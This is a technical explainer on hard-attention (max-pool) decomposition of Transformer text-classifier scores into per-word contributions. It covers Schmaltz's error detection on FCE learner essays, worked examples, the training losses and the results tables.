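# Hard-Attention Decomposition of Document Predictions into Word Contributions in Transformer Classifiers

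## What does it mean to trace a document's label back to its words?

A document classifier assigns one label to a whole text. It might label a message as spam, a film review as favourable, or a sentence as containing a grammatical error. Tracing the label back to the words means working out what each word contributed to it. This is hard mainly because the training data usually has labels only for whole documents, not for individual words.

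Suppose a language teacher runs a pupil's sentence, "There are some informations you have asked me about", through an error detector, which labels it as faulty. The teacher wants to know which word is wrong. The sentence comes from the First Certificate in English collection (FCE), a set of essays by English learners in which annotators marked the individual errors, in this case "are" and "informations". In *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, Allen Schmaltz (2021) trained a classifier on FCE with one label per sentence, treating each sentence as a document, and then derived a label for every word. The derived labels mark "informations" but not "are". A version he trained further on word labels also leaves "are" unmarked.

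Whether that is a defect depends on what the teacher asked. If the teacher wanted to know which words need changing, the answer is incomplete, since "information" takes "is", not "are". But the answer may be complete if the teacher wanted to know what led the classifier to its label, because "are" may not have affected the label.

### How a Transformer arrives at one score

These classifiers are built on the Transformer, the neural network design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A widely used example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented in *BERT*. Its input is a series of tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces, so an unusual form such as "informations" may become two pieces. Scoring a whole word then requires combining the scores of its pieces, which Schmaltz does by averaging them.

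Each token starts as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller BERT and 1,024 in the larger one. The vectors then pass through 12 or 24 layers, respectively, and each layer mixes them using an operation called self-attention. For each position, the network compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector from every position in the text by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. It divides the results by the square root of the number of entries in the key, then applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The output at that position is the sum of all positions' "value" vectors, each multiplied by its weight. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) points out that every position can draw directly on every other, whereas older designs might need several steps to carry information across a sentence.

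A token's final-layer vector is the last layer's output at that token's position. It reflects the surrounding text as well as the token itself. For example, each layer updates the vector at "informations" using "There are some" and everything that follows "informations".

A sentence of ten tokens yields ten final-layer vectors and a sentence of thirty yields thirty, but the classifying step needs one vector of fixed length. BERT's standard solution is an extra token at the front of every text, the classification or CLS token, whose final-layer vector stands for the whole document. The alternative is pooling, that is, combining the vectors of the ordinary tokens into one. Either way a linear layer finishes the job. For each class it multiplies the entries of the document vector v by learned weights w, adds the products and adds a constant, the bias b:

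document score = w · v + b

A softmax converts the class scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the positive score minus the negative score, so "document score" means that difference in two-class examples.

This design is still in common use. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts encoder classifiers with a CLS token first among five families of models for quick decisions such as spam filtering. However, the CLS token makes it hard for the teacher to trace a label back to words. According to *MaxPoolBERT* (2025), it has to hold "all the necessary information from the entire input sequence". The linear layer multiplies that one vector, and nothing in the multiplication corresponds to "informations" or to "are". The words affect the vector earlier, in the self-attention layers, where their effects are mixed together. Pooling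 over the ordinary tokens at least keeps one vector per position until the last step.

### Soft and hard attention

Pooling is broadly either soft or hard. Soft attention gives every token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and sums the weighted token vectors to produce the document vector. Hard attention either uses a token or leaves it out. Max pooling is hard in this sense because, for each feature, it keeps only the largest value across all positions.

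Take the three words "some informations arrived", and suppose that the classifier has computed two features at each position. The numbers are invented.

| | some | informations | arrived | Soft attention | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-attention weight | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | | |
| Feature A | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.35 | 3.0 |
| Feature B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.5 |

Under soft attention, the pooled value of feature A is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.35, and all three words contribute to it. Under max pooling, it is 3.0 and comes only from the position of "informations", while the value of feature B comes from the position of "arrived". Hard attention can therefore select more than one word per document, because max pooling makes a separate choice for each feature, and Schmaltz's main model has 1,000 features. Other hard-attention models choose whole words and pass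 only those to the classifier. Schmaltz calls his method a "max-pool attention-style mechanism" rather than hard attention, but the broader term fits the operation.

The word "attention" has now appeared in two places that are easy to confuse. Self-attention works inside the encoder, the stack of layers that produces the final-layer vectors. Each layer contains parallel units called heads, and each head has its own table of weights relating every token to every other token. The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables for a single sentence. Reducing them to one number per word requires choosing how to combine heads, how to combine layers, and which row or column to take. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) considers a set of options for these choices, and its formula gives 784 possible explanations of the same prediction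 for a model of this size.

Pooling attention acts once, after the encoder has finished, and gives one weight or one choice per position. Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, made this separation from the encoder explicit by setting aside the CLS token of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and attaching a soft-attention module to the final-layer vectors. Here, "soft" and "hard" describe only the pooling attention. The encoder uses self-attention in both cases, so it still mixes information across positions even when the pooling is hard.

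### A selection, a ranking or a sum

One way to trace a document's label back to its words is to select a subset of them, called a rationale, as the grounds for the prediction. Researchers use the term both for the words a model's explanation selects and for those human annotators mark.

A ranking orders words by importance but doesn't determine how many to select. Bujel and colleagues give an example from a task of finding expressions of uncertainty in biomedical writing. In the sentence "Th17 cell may not be correct, as there seems to be further complexity", one self-attention head gave "seems" a score of 0.37, "may" 0.17, and every other token 0.03 or less. These scores correctly rank the two cues, "seems" and "may", above all the other words, but a cut-off of 0.5 would select neither. Bujel and colleagues had to use annotated words to set the cut-off for this method.

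The most informative answer gives each word a signed amount, and these amounts plus a bias add up to the document score. Suppose the score for "contains an error" is 2.0, with +2.6 from "informations", +0.3 from "are", −0.4 from "about", a bias of −0.5, and nothing from the remaining words. The teacher can see that "about" counted against the label, and by how much. Sorting the amounts ranks the words and applying a cut-off selects some of them, but neither the ranking nor the selection can be used to recover the amounts. Attention weights don't supply them either, because a softmax produces only positive numbers. Mylonas and colleagues wanted scores that could also be negative, so they tried leaving out the softmax when they extracted explanations.

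A split can add up to the document's score and still be meaningless. For example, crediting 2.5 to the full stop and nothing to any word would also give 2.0 once the bias is added. To be meaningful, the amounts have to follow the steps by which the classifier computed the score. Schmaltz's max-pool decomposition aims to do this by crediting each feature's term in the document score to the token that supplied the maximum.

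### Faithful or merely plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that people often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Word scores are plausible if they agree with what people would mark, and faithful if they reflect what the model computed.

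They illustrate the gap with an imaginary tool that colours words by importance. The tool colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. The explanations look sensible only for correct predictions, so users learn when to trust the classifier and do better at their task. The tool is useful and often plausible, but it is unfaithful by design because the colours have nothing to do with how the classifier decided.

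The teacher's sentence shows that an explanation can also be faithful but less plausible. An explanation that leaves out "are" is less plausible because it agrees less well with the annotators. If the classifier did not use "are", however, that explanation is faithful, and one that added the word to please the teacher would be false.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they already knew how the model worked they would not need an explanation. They also reject human labels as a test, because an explanation must account for the model's mistakes, while human labels record what the model should have done. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs testing, since many researchers had taken attention to be interpretable by construction and later work cast doubt on that. Hard attention needs the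 same scrutiny. A split that exactly follows the last layer's arithmetic is faithful to that layer, but the vectors entering it already mix information from different words.

They also argue for asking how faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input.

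### Testing word scores against hidden labels

Plausibility, at least, can be measured. Sequence labelling means giving every token in a text its own label, and a model normally learns to do this from texts with labelled tokens. In zero-shot sequence labelling, the model must label tokens after training on only document or sentence labels. It is called "zero-shot" because the training data contains no token labels.

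Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, proposed this partly as a cheap way to build labelling tools and partly as a test of explanations. They observe that earlier researchers who used attention weights to see what a network had learned mostly showed a few examples and discussed them. A dataset such as FCE allows a better test because it has labels for both sentences and words. The experimenter trains on the sentence labels, withholds the word labels, derives a score for each word, and then compares the scores with the annotators' word labels across thousands of sentences.

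The comparison can treat the scores as a selection or as a ranking. A selection is usually measured by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's marked words that the annotators also marked) with recall (the share of the annotators' words that the model also marked). A ranking is usually measured by mean average precision, which is higher when the annotated words are nearer the top and needs no cut-off. A model can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other. On the uncertainty data, a sharpened form of soft attention from Bujel and colleagues had a higher mean average precision than Rei and Søgaard's older model (91.18 against 87.82) but a lower F1 (67.28 against 72.42).

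The model should also produce the labels without outside help. To do this, Rei and Søgaard gave each word a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as a natural cut-off, and then scaled the values to add up to one. They avoided the usual softmax, which tends to favour a single word, because a sentence may contain several errors or none. On the uncertainty data, their model's F1 was 73.26, against 79.08 for a model trained on word labels.

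By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, these figures measure only plausibility. They are still more informative than agreement from a system trained to imitate human explanations, because a zero-shot model has not learned from annotators' marks. But they also partly reflect annotation conventions. In another FCE sentence, a group "has been booked in Palace Hotel", and the annotators marked "in" and "Palace". The word "Palace" is correct, but "the" is missing before it, and a missing word has no position of its own to mark.

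## How does a hard-attention layer split the document's score among words?

The max-pool decomposition traces each part of the document score back through the linear layer and the pooling to a single token. This works because each product in the linear layer comes from one filter, a learned detector that gives each token a number, and max-pooling keeps only the filter's largest number, which comes from one token.

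The idea comes from convolutional networks for text classification. In the standard design that *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes, the network applies each filter to every window of k words, and max pooling then keeps each filter's highest value. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, traced each pooled value back to the phrase that produced it and noted that phrases that produce no pooled value have no influence on the network's decision. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, extended this to a full split of the score. For each window, they kept only the values that max pooling had selected, set the rest to zero, and passed the result through the linear layer without its bias.

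Schmaltz does much the same arithmetic on top of a Transformer, with filters that read one token at a time. In a Transformer, however, a token that no filter selects may still have influenced the decision, because self-attention can carry information from it into the vector of a selected token.

### From token vectors to the document score

A filter of width 1 has one weight for every entry in a token's vector. It multiplies matching entries, adds the products and adds a constant, the filter's own bias. For filter m and token n, this gives

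h(m,n) = f(m) · t(n) + a(m)

where t(n) is the token's vector, f(m) holds the filter's weights and a(m) is its bias. The value is high when the token's vector matches the pattern the filter has learned. The classifier then applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero and leaves the others alone, and keeps the largest result across all N positions:

g(m) = the largest of ReLU(h(m,1)), …, ReLU(h(m,N))

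The position that supplied this value is n(m), and the token there is the filter's winner.

The linear layer has a weight W(c,m) for every class c and filter m, and a bias b(c) for every class. With M filters,

score for class c = W(c,1)·g(1) + … + W(c,M)·g(M) + b(c)

With two classes, let w(m) be the positive class's weight for filter m minus the negative class's weight, and let b be the same difference between their biases. Then

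document score = w(1)·g(1) + … + w(M)·g(M) + b

A token's contribution is the sum of w(m)·g(m) over the filters whose maximum came from that token. Schmaltz computes a separate sum for each class and then subtracts, which gives the same result.

Suppose a classifier with three filters detects unfavourable film reviews, so "unfavourable" is the positive class. Its input is "The plot was dull", and the bias b is −0.5. The table gives invented values after the ReLU.

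| | The | plot | was | dull | Largest value g(m) | Weight w(m) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Filter 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Filter 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Contribution | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | 3.0 | | | 2.7 |

The first filter selects "dull", which contributes 3.0; the second selects "plot", which contributes −0.4; and the third selects "The", which contributes 0.1. The document score is 3.0 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 2.2, which gives a probability of about 0.90 that the review is unfavourable.

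"Was" contributes exactly zero because max pooling discarded the positive values that two filters gave it. "Dull" also gets nothing for its 0.8 on the second filter, and "plot" gets the whole −0.4 although it won by only 0.2. The contribution therefore shows which word won and with what value, but not by what margin. The margin matters for predicting what happens when someone removes a word.

The sign of a product comes from the weight, because the ReLU keeps g(m) from being negative. Without the ReLU, every token might have a negative value on some filter. The winner would then be the token with the least negative value, and a filter that normally supports the class would count against it. Cheng and colleagues warn that their split may misrepresent the model in this case, so they recommend a ReLU after the filters.

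### One hard choice per filter

Max pooling can be written as a weighted sum, like soft attention. The weights for the first filter are (0, 0, 0, 1), which select "dull". The weights are (0, 1, 0, 0) for the second filter and (1, 0, 0, 0) for the third. These vectors are called one-hot because they have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and they make the attention hard. Each filter has its own vector, whereas soft attention uses one set of weights for the whole document. In a sentence of 15 tokens, each token has the highest value for up to 67 of 1,000 filters on average.

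Hard choices often make a network difficult to train. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to the slope of the error, which is how much a small change in the weight would alter the error. A choice that jumps from one option to another has no usable slope. Max pooling avoids this problem because it has no separate step for making the choice. It selects the position with the largest value, and that value has a slope. In the example, raising the first filter's value at "dull" from 2.0 to 2.1 raises the document score by 0.15, while raising its value at "plot" from 0.3 to 0.4 leaves the score unchanged.

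So for each filter, only the token with the highest value passes back a training signal from a given document. The filter applies the same weights at every position, so when training changes those weights, the filter's value changes for every token, and a different token may have the highest value next time. PyTorch, a widely used software library, calculates all the slopes automatically, and Schmaltz relies on it even when he trains directly on token scores.

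These slopes also give a second way to compute the contributions. The slope of the document score is w(m) with respect to a winning value and zero with respect to a losing value. A token's contribution is the sum of its filter values, each multiplied by its slope. For "dull", this is 2.0 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.0.

When a filter's winning word changes, the document score changes smoothly, but the split among words jumps. Suppose a slight change in wording raises the second filter's value at "dull" from 0.8 to 1.01, above the 1.0 at "plot", and changes nothing else. The document score falls by only 0.004, from 2.2 to 2.196, but the contribution of "plot" goes from −0.4 to 0 and that of "dull" from 3.0 to 2.596. Two nearly identical documents with nearly identical scores can therefore have noticeably different explanations, even though both explanations correctly describe the last layer's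 arithmetic.

### Why the contributions add up exactly

With filters of width 1, the contributions plus the bias always equal the document score. The proof only requires adding the same products in a different order. Let [n(m) = n] stand for 1 if token n won filter m, and for 0 otherwise. Then

contribution of token n = Σₘ w(m)·g(m)·[n(m) = n]

Adding the contributions of all tokens and taking the sum over tokens first gives

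Σₙ contribution of token n = Σₘ w(m)·g(m)·(Σₙ [n(m) = n])

Each filter has exactly one winner, so the sum in brackets is 1 for every filter. The expression therefore reduces to Σₘ w(m)·g(m), which is the document score minus the bias b.

The sum has to cover every position that took part in the maximum, including any padding symbols that the software adds to make documents the same length. It also requires a rule for ties. Schmaltz's formula uses one winning position per filter. Cheng and colleagues' formula keeps every value equal to the maximum, so if two positions tie at 2.0, both receive credit and the total is too high. Such ties can easily happen in their model, which uses the same vector for a word wherever it occurs, so a repeated phrase produces the same filter values each time. A Transformer usually gives two occurrences of a word different vectors because their positions and surroundings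 differ. Ties at zero don't change the total under either rule, because the product is zero.

The last layer also has to be linear. Jacovi and colleagues observe that a linear layer shows exactly how much weight each pooled value has in a class's score, while with non-linear layers the question of how much each value matters is "significantly harder to answer". For instance, if the classifier multiplied two filters' pooled values together, there would be no obvious way to divide their joint effect between the filters' winners.

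The exact sum ensures that no part of the document score is lost or counted twice. The reason to credit the winning token is that its vector produced the value that entered the score. The sum alone doesn't justify that choice, since crediting everything to the full stop would also preserve the total. In a preprint, Schmaltz considered the method unsuitable for explainability "in the formal sense", because very different sets of weights can give a network the same behaviour, but useful for labelling tokens and extracting features.

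A token can win a filter without matching it well. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish deliberate winners, which score highly on a filter, from accidental ones, which win with a low value because nothing else in the text scored higher. To test this, they set a threshold for each filter in a small classifier of film reviews and replaced every winning value below it with zero. This removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. Their networks had at most 50 filters for each width and no Transformer, so the share could be quite different in Schmaltz's model. But the decomposition treats both kinds of winner alike, and some of its small contributions probably come from accidental wins.

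### Wider filters count the same credit several times

A filter of width Q reads Q neighbouring tokens. Schmaltz's general formula gives every token in the winning window the full product of the filter's value and weight, so the product is included Q times in the total. Suppose the first filter in the example had width 2 and the winning window "was dull", again with a value of 2.0 and a weight of 1.5. "Was" and "dull" would each receive 3.0, for a total of 6.0, although the filter added only 3.0 to the document score.

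In general, a filter of width Q is counted Q times in the sum of the contributions. If all filters have the same width, dividing every contribution by Q corrects the total. Otherwise, each product must be divided by its own filter's width before the products are added. Both methods give every word in a filter's window an equal share, regardless of how much each word affected the filter's output.

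The credit can be divided more fairly because the filter's value is itself a sum. The filter has a separate set of weights, or slot, for each place in the window, so Jacovi and colleagues give each word in a phrase its own slot score. In their classifier of electronics reviews, one filter gives "poorly designed junk" a value of 7.31, the sum of 5.47 for "poorly", 0.97 for "designed" and 0.87 for "junk". Under Schmaltz's formula, all three words would receive credit for 7.31. Cheng and colleagues divide the credit in proportion to the slot scores, so "poorly" would receive about 75%, "designed" 13% and "junk" 12%. The shares add up to one, so the contributions again add up to the document score without the bias.

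Proportional shares can be negative or exceed 100% when words have slot scores with opposite signs. If two words have slot scores of +3.0 and −1.0, the filter's value is 2.0 before its own bias, and the shares are 150% and −50%. The shares grow without limit as the slot scores come closer to cancelling out, so Cheng and colleagues switch to equal shares when the total is close to zero. Opposing scores are not rare, since Jacovi and colleagues found that filters often respond positively to one family of phrases while suppressing related negated phrases.

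None of this arises with width 1, since the window contains a single token. The filter can't detect a phrase such as "not dull" by combining two vectors. Any information about the neighbouring words must already be in the token's vector, and in Schmaltz's model the Transformer supplies it.

### What happens when every token gets the bias

To separate positive from negative tokens, Schmaltz adds the bias b to each token's contribution and labels the token positive if the resulting token score is above zero. In the example, the token scores are −0.4 for "The", −0.9 for "plot", −0.5 for "was" and 2.5 for "dull", so only "dull" is positive. Because b is −0.5, a token has to contribute more than 0.5 to be labeled positive.

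A token's score is what the document score would be if every other token contributed zero. For a document with one token, the two scores are the same. For longer documents, the token scores don't add up to the document score, because each token score includes the bias. Here they add up to 0.7 instead of 2.2 because they include the bias of −0.5 three extra times.

As a result, the tokens' labels can disagree with the document's label. Suppose three tokens contribute 0.4 each, the others contribute nothing, and the bias is −1. The document scores 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so it is positive. But the three tokens each score 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and the others score −1, so no token is positive. The three contributions outweigh the bias only when added together.

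Conversely, a negative document can contain a positive token. With the same bias, suppose one token contributes 1.5 and another contributes −0.9. The document scores −0.4, but the first token scores 0.5. If b were +0.5 instead, every token that won no filter would score 0.5, and the method would mark it as evidence for a class to which it contributed nothing.

The bias can be large in practice. In Schmaltz's results on a mixture of learner essays and news sentences, a version with additional training on its token scores labelled 85,270 tokens negative, and a quarter of those scored between −12.13 and −12.10. Such a narrow band would make sense if many tokens contribute almost nothing and the bias is about −12.1. If so, a token needs a contribution of roughly 12 before the method marks it, and an unmarked token may still have contributed a good deal.

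The bias sets the threshold, so shifting it marks more or fewer tokens. Schmaltz and Beam (2020), in *Exemplar Auditing for Multi-Label Biomedical Text Classification*, suggest giving users a slider for the bias, so that a clinician could choose between missing fewer relevant words and seeing fewer irrelevant ones. Moving the slider changes which tokens are marked but doesn't change any contribution. The contributions are therefore better for explaining why a document received its label, while the token scores are better for labelling tokens.

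### The layer on top of BERT

Schmaltz's main model places 1,000 filters of width 1 on top of the larger BERT. For each token, the filters take 4,396 numbers as input: 1,024 from each of BERT's top four layers and 300 from a word vector that doesn't depend on context.

Training keeps BERT's 340 million weights frozen and adjusts only the filters, the linear layer and the ordinary word vectors. The filters have 1,000 × 4,396 weights and 1,000 biases, or about 4.4 million numbers. The word vectors, for a vocabulary of 7,500 words and two special symbols, add about 2.25 million. The linear layer has two weights for each filter and two biases, or 2,002 numbers. The total is about 6.6 million, or 2% of the size of BERT.

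Freezing BERT saves a great deal of computation, which is one reason Schmaltz did it. But the filters can then find patterns only in the vectors that BERT, trained for other purposes, produces at each position. For example, BERT was not trained to keep the evidence for an error at the position of the faulty word.

The decomposition adds no weights. Once the classifier has processed a document, the filter values and winning positions are already available, so computing the contributions takes one multiplication per filter and some addition.

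Schmaltz averages the scores of a word's pieces. This is reasonable for labelling, because a word doesn't get a higher score merely for having more pieces, and the average includes the bias only once. But the averages no longer add up exactly to the document score. If the two pieces of "informations" contribute 1.2 and 0.8, they add 2.0 to the document score, while their average is 1.0. Summing the pieces' contributions instead gives word contributions that add up to the document score.

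### Scoring phrases

The score of a phrase is also a sum of its tokens' contributions, but without the bias. In the example, "was dull" scores 0 + 3.0 = 3.0, "The plot" scores 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, and the whole document scores 2.7. Schmaltz uses phrase scores to search collections of documents for the phrases most typical of each class. He scores each class separately, using that class's own weights rather than the difference between the two classes' weights, and takes a class's phrases only from documents that the classifier assigned to that class. He then ranks the phrases by their total or average score over all occurrences.

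In the FCE sentences that contain errors, the single words with the highest average scores for the error class are mostly misspellings, such as "wating" (22.5), "noize" (21.9) and "exitement" (21.2). Correctly spelled names and words, such as "Lorca" (−3.1) and "tablets" (−2.8), are at the bottom of the list. The top also includes real words, such as "toe" and "baying", which were presumably mistakes for other words. Most of these entries occur only once in the data, so their averages are usually single scores.

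A word's total score can differ greatly from its average score per occurrence. In another experiment, Schmaltz trained the classifier to distinguish original film reviews from versions that crowd workers had edited slightly to reverse the opinion. By total score, the word most typical of the edited reviews was "not", with 61.4 over 229 occurrences. "Terrible" came second with 54.3, but over only 20 occurrences. Each "terrible" therefore scored about 2.7 on average, roughly ten times the 0.27 for each "not". The average is closer to what a reader of one review would want to know, because the total also depends on how often the word appears across the collection.

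Longer phrases tend to repeat the same finding. Among the top five-word phrases for edited reviews, "Come is indeed a terrible" and "a terrible work of speculative" have the same average score, 10.3. Both contain "a terrible", which probably accounts for nearly all of the score. Schmaltz removed some of this repetition by dropping further phrases with the same score from the list.

A phrase's score has no separate term for what its words mean together. If "not" reverses the meaning of "dull", that can affect the score only through the tokens' vectors, which the Transformer adjusts to each other before the phrase's score is added up.

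### One set of winners for many labels

The decomposition works for any number of classes. The filters and their winners depend only on the text, and each class has its own row of weights. Suppose the example classifier had a second label, "discusses the story", with weights of 0.1, 1.2 and 0 for the three filters. "Dull" would contribute 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2 to this label, "plot" would contribute 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.2, and "The" would contribute nothing. "Was" can't contribute to any label because it won no filter.

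Schmaltz and Beam applied this to hospital discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a collection of de-identified patient records. The labels are diagnosis and procedure codes, and a note can have several. The experiments used either the 50 most common codes or all 8,921. For each code, the linear layer has one row of weights for "on" and another for "off", and subtracting the second from the first gives a document score for that code. Each token has one contribution per code. With all 8,921 codes, a note of 2,500 tokens, the longest they allowed, has more than 22 million contributions.

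Their classifier doesn't use a Transformer. In early tests, frozen BERT vectors made the results considerably worse, which they attribute to the difference between BERT's training text and the abbreviated language of clinical notes. They used ordinary word vectors instead, with filters of widths 1, 3, 4 and 5. Each product from a filter of width 5 goes in full to five tokens, so the token contributions no longer add up exactly to the document's score.

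They also partly resolved the disagreement between token and document labels. After additional training, their model assigns a code if the sum of the document score and the largest token score is above zero, using a separate copy of the linear layer for the document score. It highlights a token only if the token's score is positive and the sum of that score and the document score is also positive, so a highlighted token always belongs to a code that the model assigned to the note. However, a high enough document score can lead the model to assign a code even when no token has a positive score, and the clinician then sees a diagnosis with nothing highlighted.

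## How is the model trained, and do its word scores match human annotation?

The max-pool decomposition can compute word scores from any trained weights, so how well the scores match human annotation depends on the training objective. Schmaltz trains the same classifier in three ways: on document labels alone, on document labels with an added constraint on the highest and lowest token scores, and on labels for individual tokens. All three use the same formula for the scores.

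### Three training losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. All three versions use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The probability comes from the function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), which turns any score s into a number between 0 and 1. For a document with score s,

loss = −log σ(s) if the document is positive

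loss = −log(1 − σ(s)) if the document is negative

"The plot was dull" has a document score of 2.2, so its loss is about 0.11 if the review is unfavourable and 2.3 if it isn't. Training on document labels alone minimises only this loss. Schmaltz also selects the final model without using word labels, keeping the version with the best sentence F1 on a separate set of development sentences.

The added constraint comes from Rei and Søgaard, who observed that a sentence label carries some information about the words. A correct sentence contains no faulty words, and even a faulty sentence normally contains some correct ones. They therefore added two penalties to the loss of their soft-attention model. One pushes the lowest attention value in each sentence towards 0, and the other pushes the highest towards the sentence's own label, 0 or 1. Schmaltz applies the same idea, which he calls min-max,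 to token scores:

L_min = −log(1 − σ(lowest token score))

L_max = −log σ(highest token score) if the document is positive

L_max = −log(1 − σ(highest token score)) if the document is negative

In the film review, the lowest token score was −0.9 for "plot" and the highest was 2.5 for "dull". L_min is therefore 0.34. L_max is 0.08 if the review is unfavourable and 2.58 if it isn't. In the second case, training would sharply lower the score of "dull". Schmaltz averages the two losses and trains on the average after ordinary training has finished. Rei and Søgaard trained on all their losses at once, so they had to choose a weight for the penalties (0.01). Schmaltz doesn't need this weight because the training is split into two stages.

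Min-max uses only two token scores from each document. A sentence with four errors satisfies it as soon as one error scores well above zero and some other word scores well below, so it does not reward finding the other three. Because every token score includes the bias, training can also lower the lowest score by lowering the bias, which may be why the fine-tuned model's bias seems to be around −12.

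To train with token labels, Schmaltz applies the same cross-entropy loss to each token's score and averages it over the tokens. Training starts from the weights of the sentence-trained model, and each word piece gets the label of its whole word. The loss no longer uses the sentence label, so the token scores are trained directly as predictions instead of being a by-product of sentence classification.

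### Finding errors without word labels

The FCE data has 28,700 sentences for training, 2,200 for development and 2,700 for testing. Annotators marked 15.2% of the words in the test sentences. Every trained model in the table except the one in the last row learned from sentence labels only. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word, here in both directions. The two LSTM rows are Rei and Søgaard's averages over five training runs.

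| Model | Sentence F1 | Word precision | Word recall | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every word | 80.88 | 15.20 | 100.00 | 26.39 |
| LSTM with soft attention | 85.14 | 28.04 | 29.91 | 28.27 |
| Max-pool decomposition, no BERT, widths 3 to 5 | 84.24 | 20.43 | 50.75 | 29.13 |
| Max-pool decomposition, BERT, widths 3 to 5 | 86.35 | 26.76 | 61.82 | 37.36 |
| Max-pool decomposition, BERT, width 1 | 86.28 | 47.67 | 36.70 | 41.47 |
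| LSTM trained on word labels | – | 49.15 | 26.96 | 34.76 |

The width-1 model over BERT has the highest F1, higher even than the LSTM trained on word labels. Just under half of the words it marks match the annotators' marks, and it finds a little over a third of all the words the annotators marked.

The width-1 model is 13.2 points ahead of the soft-attention LSTM, and much of this lead comes from BERT, which was pretrained on 3.3 billion words of text. Without BERT, the decomposition is ahead by only 0.9 points. Using BERT with the same filters (and switching to a different set of ordinary word vectors) adds 8.2 points, and reducing the filter width to 1 adds the other 4.1. Those 4.1 points also depend on BERT, because without it a width-1 filter would process each word in isolation.

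The width-1 model also had more filters (1,000 instead of 300), so the 4.1-point difference can't be attributed to width alone. But width probably explains the change in precision, because a wide filter also credits the correct words next to an error. Precision and recall imply that the model with wide filters marked about 35% of all words, while the width-1 model marked about 12%, much closer to the annotators' 15%.

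The comparison without BERT, 29.13 against 28.27, is the closer test of hard against soft pooling, and the scores are roughly even. In the preprint, Schmaltz judges that differences of two points either way are probably noise for models of this kind. Despite similar F1 scores, the decomposition marked about 38% of the words and the LSTM about 16%. The decomposition's F1 is less than three points above that of marking every word.

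The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. The LSTM processes the whole sentence and the letters in each word, which should help with misspellings. The filters without BERT cover windows of three to five words and use a vocabulary of 7,500. However, the LSTM was trained with the min-max penalties, while the decomposition was not. These differences could hide an advantage for either kind of pooling.

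### What the other two losses change

Researchers usually score error detection with F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall, because they assume learners mind false alarms more than missed errors. The next table compares versions of the width-1 model over BERT. The F1 values in its last two rows are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 |
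|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels | 47.67 | 36.70 | 44.98 | 41.47 |
| Sentence labels, then min-max | 54.87 | 29.10 | 46.62 | 38.04 |
| Sentence labels, threshold set on 1,000 sentences with word labels | 63.89 | 23.27 | 47.36 | 34.1 |
| Word labels | 75.00 | 31.40 | 58.70 | 44.3 |

Min-max raises precision by about seven points and lowers recall by about eight, as expected from a loss that requires only one error per sentence. F0.5 rises by 1.6 points, which is within Schmaltz's margin for noise, and F1 falls by 3.4. Setting a new threshold from 1,000 labelled sentences has a similar effect on F0.5 and changes only one number in the model.

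Word labels help much more, raising F0.5 to 58.70. This is slightly above the 57.28 of the best earlier system, an LSTM over BERT also trained on word labels, but the gap is again within the noise. The gain over sentence labels is only about three points in F1, because the word-trained model is far more precise but finds fewer of the errors.

All versions do worse on text unlike the learners' essays. Schmaltz added 2,000 sentences from news articles to the test set and treated them all as correct. The precision of the sentence-trained model fell from 47.67 to 21.84, and that of the word-trained model from 75.00 to 43.44. Judging from the published figures, the sentence-trained model marked about 11% of the words in the news sentences, almost the same share as in the essays, so its marks are weak evidence of errors in text unlike its training data.

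Adding 50,000 news sentences to the training data didn't solve the problem. The sentence-trained model's F0.5 rose only from 23.76 to 28.56 on the mixed test set, and it fell from 44.98 to 39.57 on the original essays. When the model was also trained with the min-max loss, precision on the mixed test set reached 61.80, but recall fell to 11.67. Schmaltz suspects that the imbalance in the training data is the cause. Most training sentences were now correct, and for a correct sentence both parts of the min-max loss push scores down.

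### Equal sentence scores, unequal word scores

The models in the first table have nearly the same sentence F1, between 84 and 87, but their word F1 ranges from 28 to 41. This is partly because sentence F1 has little room to vary. About 68% of the test sentences contain an error, so a classifier that labels every sentence as faulty gets a sentence F1 of 80.88.

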